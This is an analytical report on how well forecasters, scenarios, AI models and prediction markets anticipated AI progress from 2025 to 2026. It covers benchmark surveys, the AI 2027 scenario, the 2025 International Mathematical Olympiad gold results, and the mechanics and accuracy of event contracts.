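| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 | 76.5% |
| Revenue (annualised) | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.27 | 57.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. SWE-bench scores rose less than forecast, while Cybench and OSWorld scores rose more. The revenue forecast was by far the least accurate.

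Some of the outcomes are uncertain. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later changed it to 72.6%, which raised the forecast error from about six points to nearly thirteen. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the outcome came from a somewhat different test than the one respondents had forecast. The RE-Bench figure comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them, in which case the median forecast was too low.

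Across the five benchmarks, 557 of the 684 valid intervals (81%) contained the outcome. This suggests very good calibration, but the evidence is limited because the intervals cover only five outcomes, and everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same one. If all of them had given the same range for Cybench, either every interval would have contained the outcome or none would. Also, only a little over a third of respondents gave valid intervals.

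### Why Cybench and revenue went wrong

The organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%. They had missed a public test by the US AI Safety Institute in which OpenAI's o1 model scored 45%. The median forecast of 62% implied that the odds of solving a task would triple from the 35% baseline. Tripling the odds from 45% would have given 71%, so the outdated figure explains nearly half of the 20-point miss.

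Some of the rest came from a mistaken guess about the labs' behaviour. Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts thought that labs would hold back high scores on a hacking test to avoid scrutiny. But Anthropic published a score showing that its Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had set up, as Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, notes in a review of her own forecasts.

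The revenue question also started from an old figure. It was about annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and the $4.7 billion starting value included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the newer figure. This is much closer to the actual $30.4 billion but still well short, because revenue grew nearly fivefold from that figure.

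Respondents had some evidence that the total would be higher. The question's background notes included OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025. Because revenue was rising through the year, this implied that OpenAI's annualised revenue alone would exceed $11.6 billion by December.

Another possible cause is that people confused annualised revenue with the year's total, which is lower for a growing company. Cotra misread the question this way, but she doubts that it affected her forecast of about $17 billion, because she got that number by multiplying the starting value supplied. Of the 33 explanations Epoch AI read, nine clearly used annualised revenue and only two clearly used the full-year figure, so the misreading probably wasn't the main cause.

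Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, according to Epoch AI. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much.

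These questions were hard to resolve as well as to forecast. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question on chemical and biological threats unresolved, but Epoch AI's final table counts it as a "yes". A fourth question, on persuasion, stayed unresolved because OpenAI had dropped the category.

### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three weeks after the survey opened, and the best published score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 24%. AI Futures Project counts 138 respondents who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it, so comparing the two groups can show how much the news changed people's expectations.

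The o3 announcement raised the median forecast from roughly 11% to roughly 51%, compared with a final score of 40.7%. These medians come from Epoch AI's description of the earlier one as "around 30% below" the final score and the later one as "around 10% too high". Epoch AI must mean percentage points, because a median 30% lower in relative terms would be about 28%, and Binksmith and colleagues say that o3's 24% had already exceeded the earlier median.

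The overall median of 40% was thus almost exactly right because it combined two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. If OpenAI had waited until February to announce o3, the median would probably have been close to 11%, making FrontierMath the survey's worst benchmark forecast instead of its best.

The comparison was uncontrolled, because different people answered before and after the announcement, and the later group had also seen several weeks of other news. But a 40-point difference is much too large to attribute to small differences between the groups, especially when the announcement was about the test they were forecasting.

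The leaderboard also suggests that seeing the o3 announcement helped forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came eighth among those who forecast before the announcement but only 41st overall, which means 33 of the 40 people ahead of him had forecast after it. Cotra still came third, even though she registered her forecasts on 13 December, a week before the announcement.

Respondents who forecast after o3 had a better idea of what was possible, but the number they relied on came from OpenAI's own test. OpenAI had commissioned Epoch AI to create FrontierMath and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 questions. In Epoch AI's own tests of o3, the highest score was about 18.7%.

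The gap does not show that OpenAI trained on the answers, since a lab may let its model work longer on each problem or test a different version from the one it later releases. The more immediate problem for a forecaster is that the starting value came from OpenAI and the final score came from Epoch AI, whose scores were often somewhat lower.

SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem. Epoch AI's summary gives 71.7% as the best score after o3, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count it because it allowed five attempts at each problem. The best eligible score in December was 62%. The next table recalculates the forecasts as if respondents had expected the same growth from a better starting value. That growth is a multiple of the odds of success for the benchmarks and of the dollar figure for revenue.

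| Measure | Starting value used | Better starting value | Median forecast | Same growth from better value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 62% | 88% | 83% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 71% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | 18.7% | about 51% | about 43% | 40.7% |
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $6.4bn | $16bn | $21.8bn | $30.4bn |

The correction brings every forecast closer to the outcome, whether the original was too high or too low. It benefits from hindsight, since Epoch AI's score for o3 didn't exist when the forecasts were made and some respondents had started from 55% on SWE-bench. Still, a good part of the apparent optimism or pessimism about AI was an error about current scores at the time of the forecast. Outsiders can sometimes fix such errors by checking how a lab obtained its latest score.

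A better starting value might not have helped much on SWE-bench if scores had little room left to rise. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems. A forecast of 88% could therefore only come true if one model solved slightly more problems than all of those models combined.

People who know a benchmark well can also misjudge future scores. Epoch AI's review says that in May 2025 its writer expected the best FrontierMath score to clearly pass 50% by December, and thought even 75% was reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. He now thinks that these levels did not match how difficult the problems were for models, and that he gave too much weight to o3.

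A prediction market on the same question was right but not very informative. At one point, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* gave an 89% chance to a single answer that covered every score from 30% to 100%. The other options split the range from 2% to 30% into four, which suggests that whoever wrote them expected a low score.

### AI 2027 was too fast

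The AI Futures Project, which helped to run the survey, made less accurate predictions for 2025 in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI automating programming and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. The project compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with reality in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each prediction, it estimated how fast the world was moving relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65.

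That number depends on how they combined the predictions. Treating all 15 separately gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. They preferred to average by category because they considered computing power less informative about the pace of AI progress. This choice made their scenario look worse, so it probably wasn't self-serving.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was again too high. In the scenario, the score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The 72% starting value is close to the o3 result that Binksmith and colleagues excluded, so the scenario may have had the same problem as the survey, though we can't tell how much this affected the forecast.

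The accuracy of the scenario's forecast for METR's time horizons depends on which version we grade. A graph published with the scenario contained an error, and progress ran at only 0.66 times the speed it showed. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model trajectory that reached the scenario's milestones on time. Readers in April 2025 saw only the graph's curve, so it seems fair to grade the public forecast on that curve, even if the underlying model was better.

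The scenario came close on revenue, forecasting $18 billion a year for the leading company, a stand-in for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. It overestimated how quickly OpenAI's valuation would rise and how much AI would speed up the labs' own software research.

Forecasts of how much AI speeds up programmers are difficult to grade. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimate that AI was making programmers about twice as fast. At the low end of the evidence behind it, a METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. At the high end, a survey of Anthropic's staff found an average of 4 times. Because these estimates of the present differ by a factor of nearly four, we can't say much about the accuracy of a forecast made a year earlier.

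### Expert forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of 339 experts every month or so, together with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts come from universities, policy organisations and the AI industry, so some may be insiders.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey round held from 20 November to 20 December 2025. Panellists predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the best score for 2026 can't be lower than that.

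Reaching a five-year forecast so quickly is weak evidence of a large forecasting error, because the test was so small. A reader commented that it had just 15 problems, so 14% corresponds to about two correct answers and 33% to five. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that solves a third of such problems on average could easily get anywhere from three to seven right on a set of 15. The experts' forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, but only by about three problems.

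The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons provide a better test. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round that opened on 20 April. The question used an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. The longest time horizon at that rate was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

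On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and less than half an hour below the other two medians, with more than seven months still to go. None of these forecasts can be fully scored until the year ends, but it now looks very unlikely that any of the medians will prove too high.

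Simple extrapolation would have given a higher number than the median expert's forecast. Growth from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours on 31 December requires a doubling every 216 days. METR's 50% measure has doubled every 196 days over the long run, and faster since 2024. If the 80% measure grows at similar rates, the median expert expected progress to be slower than even the long-run trend.

The longer forecasts look cautious for the same reason. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, while superforecasters expected it in 2028 and the public in 2037. Even if the horizon grew only at its long-run pace from the level METR reported in May, it would reach eight hours early in 2027.

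AI Digest and the AI Futures Project also ran a survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. Its questions again cover benchmark scores and revenue. The results, which will be available after the end of the year, should show whether the respondents' success in 2025 was more than luck.

### Asking AI models instead

Outsiders can also ask a language model for a forecast. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with CUSP, a test covering 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. About a quarter of the advances were in AI, including new records on benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond.

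The models were poor at judging whether an advance would happen by a given date. GPT-5.4 answered 49.1% of these questions correctly, no better than guessing, while someone who always said "no" would have scored 57%. When asked for a date, all six models tended to give one that was too late. Their median errors ranged from four months to more than two years.

Dates were easier to predict in AI than in most of the other sciences. Wu and colleagues score a date as e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so the right month scores 1 and an error of ten months scores about 0.37. The average score was 0.481 for AI, equivalent to being wrong by about seven months every time, and 0.272 for biology, equivalent to about 13 months.

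But the test makes late answers more likely, because all of its dated questions concern advances that did happen by March 2026. Suppose ten advances each have an even chance of arriving in 2025 or 2027. A sensible forecaster might answer 2026, the middle of the range, for all ten. If we grade her only on those that arrived in 2025, all her answers will be a year late, even though she had no bias.

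Questions written before the outcome avoid this problem, and the study includes one about OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the computer-use test. In April 2026 the record was 79.6%, and the researchers asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that mark in May. All the models had predicted a later date, which fits the general finding, but this is only one question.

Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background information. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and were better on dates too. The participants answered after many of the advances had happened. They were told to skip any they recognised, but they may still have remembered something without noticing.

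GPT-4o is also an old model, and AI forecasters have improved since. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a seasonal Metaculus tournament that ended in September 2026. The questions covered general news. Success on them is some reason to expect better forecasts of AI progress, but it may not carry over fully.

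A narrower task is to predict a model's score from a written description of the benchmark and the test conditions. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) finds that GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.8 percentage points on 1,523 results from 2025. The formula from Ho and colleagues had a smaller typical error, about ten points, but it used other scores for the same models and benchmarks.

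The order of scores was easier to predict than the scores themselves. A forecaster who expects 60% on one test and 40% on another may be 15 points too high on both and still put them in the right order. Knowing the order could help a lab decide which tests to run first, but it is little use for predicting whether a score will cross a threshold, where an error of 15 points can easily change the answer.

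### A steady bias?

If outsiders always underestimated AI by about the same amount, their forecasts could be corrected by adding a few points. In late 2026 there was a case for doing so. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's own projections from March 2025 were also too slow.

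Across the wider record, forecasts have missed in both directions, so a fixed correction would not reliably improve them. Respondents to the 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks overall, while AI 2027 mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. Cotra's forecasts were too high on every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath, but far too low on revenue. Adding a few points to every forecast would have improved accuracy on Cybench but reduced it on SWE-bench.

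The forecasts from 2022 looked two or three years ahead, which gave errors more time to build up. But the horizon can't fully explain the errors, because shorter forecasts also missed. The expert panel's forecasts for the year about to begin were too low, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts were too high over less than nine months.

The choice of forecasters probably matters more. Many of the people who answered the 2025 survey already expected very rapid progress, so they will look well informed in a fast year but overexcited in a slow one. We have only one scored year for them, and it was fast. The same caution applies to Todd's comparison, since a period of rapid progress favors whoever expected the most.

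A group's tendency can also change. In 2022 the superforecasters were much more sceptical about AI than the experts. In the spring of 2026 they gave a slightly higher median than the experts for METR's measure at the end of the year, and expected eight-hour tasks two years sooner. Correcting their new forecasts based on the 2022 tournament would assume that they had learned nothing from it.

We also can't tell from accuracy over a year or two whose view of the more distant future to trust. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions was likewise almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risks.

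## Why did the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad result surprise so many forecasters?

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given such a result a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Just before the announcements, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the chance at about 40%, but far fewer people had expected a general-purpose language model to win gold. Some traders who bet real money on gold still stood to lose, because their contract named other organisations as the judges.

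### The public evidence, July 2024 to July 2025

The IMO is a contest for secondary-school students from more than 100 countries. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to write full proofs for three problems, each worth seven points. Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold, so the score required depends on how well the human contestants do. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), written shortly before the contest, four complete solutions had been enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, and five had been needed in the other seven.

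Google DeepMind had reached silver level in July 2024, with 28 of 42 points. Its AlphaProof system, which writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, solved three problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. AlphaProof had several days, far longer than the contestants. Its three problems included the last one, which was the hardest for humans, but it solved that problem by working through a long list of cases. It failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, where that approach didn't work.

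Language models were much worse at proofs than at problems with short answers. Labs had trained them largely on short-answer problems because a program can check the answers, but a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. The USAMO, an American contest with the same format as the IMO, took place on 19 and 20 March 2025, and leading models scored less than 5% on it. Google's newer Gemini 2.5 scored about 25% in a test in early April, according to traders commenting on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*. By the summer, the best released models could solve two of the six USAMO problems. In May, Google announced that Deep Think, an unreleased mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro that explores several solutions in parallel, had solved a third, harder problem.

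The Olympiad's exams were on 15 and 16 July. MathArena, a project that has human graders mark models' answers to new contest problems, then tested the released models on the Olympiad problems. TheBayesian (2025) reported in *TheBayesian's Shortform* that Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 31%. That is about 13 points, and gold required 35.

On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points by solving the first five problems. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Deep Think. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the human time limits. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes both announcements and reports that the Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its model's.

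The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results too closely. A team that might not earn bronze with a single attempt can reliably win gold if it makes many attempts and submits only the best, or withdraws silently if all of them fail. His objection applies to comparisons with students and between labs, but it casts less doubt on the proofs, because OpenAI published its model's solutions for anyone to check.

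### What forecasters expected

The most carefully argued early forecasts came from Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed in public about how suddenly AI would advance. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded that he gave less than an 8% chance to an AI winning gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano had first thought 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate after looking up old problems and medal thresholds.

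Christiano also proposed how much credit the winner should get. Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, so Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, meaning that an observer who had trusted the two men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Even a clear win on one question like this is modest evidence about who understands AI better.

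Christiano expected any gold to come partly from luck. Geometry, inequalities and some kinds of algebra are nearly mechanical for a computer, so a specialised prover might win gold in a year with many such problems and a low threshold. He was more confident that machines would fail on hard combinatorics, and put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four years below 4%.

That second forecast was correct, but only narrowly. His rule counted problem 6 as the hardest unless problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, in which case it counted problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025 the hardest problem was again combinatorics, and neither lab's model solved it.

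Other forecasts moved quickly as the date approached. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes median predictions for the first AI gold medal: 2043 as of July 2021, then 2029, 2028 and finally 2026 as of July 2024.

Manifold prices fell in the months before the contest. Commenters in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) recalled that the market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement had once been around 85% and was at about 40% before OpenAI's announcement. Stored copies of the second market are undated, but ordered by number of traders, they show a price of 52% with 216 traders, 38% with 318 and 43% with 329. Traders cited the poor USAMO scores as a reason for doubt, so the scores probably explain some of the decline.

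A forecast of 40% for something that happens is not a serious error. Its Brier score is 0.36, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast and at least 0.85 for Christiano's 8%.

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's article, was more confident than the market about the medal. He gave AlphaProof or a similar Google system a 70% chance of gold, provided that Google released its results. He gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Google then entered a language model instead of AlphaProof, and both labs' models solved problem 3. Burnham was right about the medal but wrong about the kind of system that would win it, and he wrote afterwards that he had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

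### What OpenAI's staff expected

Noam Brown, one of the three researchers on OpenAI's core team, said that people at a leading lab usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else. But the techniques behind this result were so recent, he wrote, that it was "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI". *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces his statement.

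The team gave more detail in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The ideas had started to come together about six months earlier, and the team pushed for the Olympiad only in the last two. Around the start of that push, Brown offered to bet a colleague that the team would win gold. The colleague said he would take the other side at two-to-one odds, which implies he put the chance below one in three, but he declined because betting against the team seemed bad for morale. Alexander Wei, who had developed the main technique, had thought a 2025 gold unlikely when he joined OpenAI. Sheryl Hsu, the third member, recalled that a month or two before the contest, the model still needed to improve a lot.

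The dates support Brown's main claim, although these are the winners' recollections and may overstate the odds against them. Contestants first saw the problems on 15 July and OpenAI announced its score on 19 July, so nobody could have known the result more than a few days before the announcement. In June, an insider could know only that a new training method was working on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Brown thought that was enough to bet on, but his colleague did not.

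The colleague's estimate was also lower than the probability on Manifold shortly before the announcement. The two aren't directly comparable, because the market covered every lab and his estimate covered only OpenAI. Still, at least one insider was no more optimistic than the public, which fits Brown's account that the result surprised people inside the lab.

### Were the problems within reach?

In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Burnham argued that the medals revealed little about progress. He used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. On Chen's scale, 5 is very easy for an Olympiad problem, 25 is medium, 40 is hard and 50 is "brutal". The models solved five problems, rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, but not the sixth, which was rated 50.

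An Olympiad normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 Olympiad had five problems rated 25 or below for difficulty, and only one other since 2000 had that many. AI systems had already solved harder individual problems: Deep Think solved a USAMO problem rated 30 in May, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. In MathArena's test on the 2025 problems, even the publicly released Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the one rated 25 in at least one of four attempts and earned substantial partial credit on the two rated 15.

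To estimate how much this spread helped, imagine a system that always solves easy and medium problems and never solves hard ones. In a normal year it would solve four problems, which was enough for gold about 30% of the time over the previous decade. In 2025 it would have solved five and won gold. The 30% figure is probably too high, since four solutions tend to be enough when the problems are unusually hard, and in those years the system might fail a medium problem too. By this estimate, a trader who thought in June that AI had reached exactly this level should have priced gold at around 30%, plus a little for the chance that it would solve a hard problem. Manifold's 40% looks quite sensible, and a good part of what followed was luck.

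However, real systems lacked the imaginary system's perfect reliability. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of writing a flawless proof for each of the five problems, independently. Its chance of getting all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. To have a 50% chance, it would need 87% on each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31% was far below that, although for every attempt it wrote 32 solutions and selected one by comparing them in pairs. OpenAI's and Google's models each submitted one proof per problem and lost no points on any of the five. Burnham conceded that this reliability was a real achievement. It was also the ability that the USAMO scores had given forecasters most reason to doubt.

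Chen's ratings measure difficulty for people, which can be a poor guide to difficulty for machines. The first problem was the easiest of the six, rated 5, yet no released model solved it in MathArena's test. A human notices that removing one line along the edge of a triangle leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle, but the two labs' models needed paragraphs of algebra to establish this. A forecaster who knew all six ratings in advance might still have expected a failure among the first five.

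The strongest support for Burnham's view came from outside the labs. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reports gold-level results from a procedure in which a model repeatedly checks and revises its own proofs. The models used included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was public before the contest. If the result holds, a publicly available model already had the ability but needed a better method to bring it out. However, the paper appeared after the contest, and Epoch AI noted in August that nobody had independently verified a claim of this kind for Gemini. The result is therefore better evidence about the model than about what a forecaster could have known in June.

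In a reply to TheBayesian's note, one writer instead extended METR's time-horizon trend. OpenAI's o3 could complete 20-minute tasks 80% of the time and had been public for about three months. The writer added six months for the lab's presumed head start and assumed that the horizon doubled every three months, which gives a horizon of 160 minutes. Olympiad contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so the writer concluded that the result was not very surprising after all. With METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the same calculation gives only 53 minutes. The conclusion depends on a growth rate chosen after the event and on the assumption that a trend in software tasks also holds for mathematical proofs.

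So Burnham's argument explains why an AI system won gold better than it explains why this kind of system did. TheBayesian similarly found gold from Google unremarkable, because the previous year's specialised system might well have solved these problems, but found gold from an ordinary reasoning model remarkable. Harmonic's system, which writes formal proofs as AlphaProof does, also solved the five easier problems, which makes TheBayesian's guess about specialised systems more plausible.

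### Bets that a gold score could not win

Polymarket had a contract on whether any AI would win a gold medal at the IMO by the end of 2025. It drew 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. Yet after both labs' announcements, a "Yes" share cost a tenth of a cent.

The reason was in the rules, which named two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad prize, and required one of them to show that an AI had won "the challenge/prize". A score announced by OpenAI, or even one certified by the Olympiad's coordinators, did not meet that condition. The Grand Challenge also required the winning AI to be open-source before the first day of the contest, and neither lab's model was. Yudkowsky noticed this requirement when he made his forecast and said he was predicting the technical capability instead.

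The trading record shows no formal settlement, but it ends with "No" at 99.9 cents, so traders evidently had little doubt about the outcome. Anyone who bought "Yes" because they correctly expected a gold score would have lost nearly all of their stake.

Before the contest, one trader pointed out on Manifold that gold was trading at 30% on real-money markets and 70% on Manifold. Another guessed that the real-money contracts required an open-source AI. If the wording explained the whole difference, the prices implied a chance of 0.30/0.70, or about 43%, that a gold score would count under the real-money contracts, which was much too high for Polymarket's contract.

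Christiano avoided this problem by writing down in advance what he would accept. He explained on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he wanted a credible public announcement about an AI built before 15 July 2025. The AI had to keep to the time limits and submit a single proof for each problem. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The market price rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market resolved on 9 December.

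The table applies the earlier split between existence, publication and resolution to the main forecasts.

| Forecast | Probability or date | Step that decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: gold in 2022–2025 | under 8% | Existence. He later said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. |
| Manifold: gold in 2025 | about 40% | Existence. Released models gave little sign of the reliability that the labs' new ones would show. |
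| Burnham: AlphaProof or similar wins gold | 70%, if released | Publication. Google announced a result from a different system. |
| Burnham: language model finds a creative solution or solves problem 3 or 6 | 5% | Existence, helped by the wording. Problem 3 is usually hard, but more than 15% of contestants solved this one. |
| Polymarket: gold by the end of 2025 | unknown before the contest | Resolution. The named sources had to recognise a winner. |

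Other questions also depended on whether a model was open-source or publicly available. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) at one point had a median date of 12 June 2026. The median for Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* was 21 November 2025, from just 15 forecasters. The public could not use the models that earned the July scores, so those scores did not settle either question. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved as "No" on 29 July, although Huang and Yang's claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro, if correct, would be a good argument for "Yes".

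Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* (2025) opened on 12 November 2025 and kept the previous year's two organisations as its sources. "Yes" traded at 82 cents in June 2026, before that year's Olympiad, and at 22 cents by late August. AI models had already reached gold level in 2025, so traders were probably less worried about the mathematics than about whether either organisation would declare a winner. Only about $4,000 changed hands between the two dates, so a few people reading the rules more closely could have moved the price that far.

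## What do market prices say about a lab's next result?

An event contract pays if a stated event happens, such as a release by a certain date. An Olympiad contract was directly about an AI result, although its wording could prevent it from paying on a gold score. Share prices and government bond yields relate to AI less directly. A share price depends on a company's future profits, which one result may or may not change. A bond yield depends partly on how fast investors expect the whole economy to grow, and AI is only one influence on that.

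### How trading sets a price

Suppose sellers on an exchange offer 500 contracts at 42 cents, 500 at 45 and 1,000 at 50. A trader who thinks the event is 60% likely buys the cheapest contracts first. Once she has spent $435, the lowest remaining offer is 50 cents, so she has raised the price by eight cents. Someone who disagrees can sell and push it back down, but if nobody does, the price reflects one trader's opinion.

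When few people trade, the gap between buying and selling prices is also wide. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offers contracts on the company's value when it first sells shares to the public. The table shows three of the valuation ranges. Buying "No" at 85 cents is the same bet as selling "Yes" at 15 cents, so the prices of "Yes" and "No" give the lowest and highest probabilities at which a trader has no reason to buy either contract.

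| Valuation | Cost of "Yes" | Cost of "No" | Probabilities at which neither offer is worth taking | Displayed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 68.3¢ | 37.3¢ | 62.7–68.3% | 66% |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 21¢ | 85¢ | 15–21% | 18% |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 11.1¢ | 96.8¢ | 3.2–11.1% | 7% |

The displayed probability is the midpoint of that range, so a displayed 7% means somewhere between 3% and 11%, which is a large difference for an unlikely event.

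Fees widen the range further, because with a fee of two cents per contract, a trader who thinks the event is 70% likely would not buy at 69 cents. But fees can't explain every odd price. Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 7?*, a copy of a Polymarket contract's trading data, shows no fees on about $2 million of trades.

A price of 3 or 4 cents on a contract that runs for over a year may reflect a probability of practically zero, because money tied up in a bet could otherwise earn interest. Suppose a savings account pays 4% a year and a contract on an impossible event runs for twelve months. Traders can profit from an overpriced "Yes" by buying "No" and waiting. But at 96 cents, "No" earns about 4%, no more than the savings account, so "Yes" can stay at around 4 cents even if every trader knows that the event will not happen. The effect is only about a third of a cent for a contract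 that settles in a month, and an exchange that pays interest on stakes removes it.

### How accurate AI contracts have been

No published study seems to measure calibration on AI contracts alone. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) measures calibration by subject on Kalshi and Polymarket, but it puts Polymarket's technology launches in a category called "Other" with celebrity events and memes. That category holds 42.5% of Polymarket's markets, so its calibration would be weak evidence about AI contracts.

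The closest available evidence is Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), which examines 6,797 contracts on subjects that might inform someone's decisions. Heavier trading was associated with better accuracy among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but the relationship was not statistically significant for shorter ones. Most contracts on the best AI model of the month would fall in the shorter group, so heavy trading in one is little reason to trust its price.

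The article also dismisses the AI contracts themselves. It counts about $25 million of trading on which lab will have the top model by some date, but judges these contracts too poor to guide anyone choosing a model or writing a regulation. It objects that weekly contracts settle too soon to inform a decision, and that the Arena leaderboard measures visitors' votes instead of performance on tasks. These objections are to the questions being traded, and the prices could still be accurate. The writer also runs a company that sells AI forecasts, a competing product.

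Contracts on release dates are easier to check. Shortly before GPT-5 came out, Polymarket traders put a 75% chance on a release by 10 August 2025, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. The price had risen after Sam Altman appeared on a podcast and posted on X, and after leaks in the press. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.06.

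In July 2026, traders gave a 78% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-6 Astra by 30 September. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had slowed the release because of possible cybersecurity risks. By 19 August, the price had fallen to about 72%, with 59% for a release by 15 September, as 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026) reports. Traders on another exchange, Myriad, gave a 39% chance of a release in the week from 31 August to 6 September.

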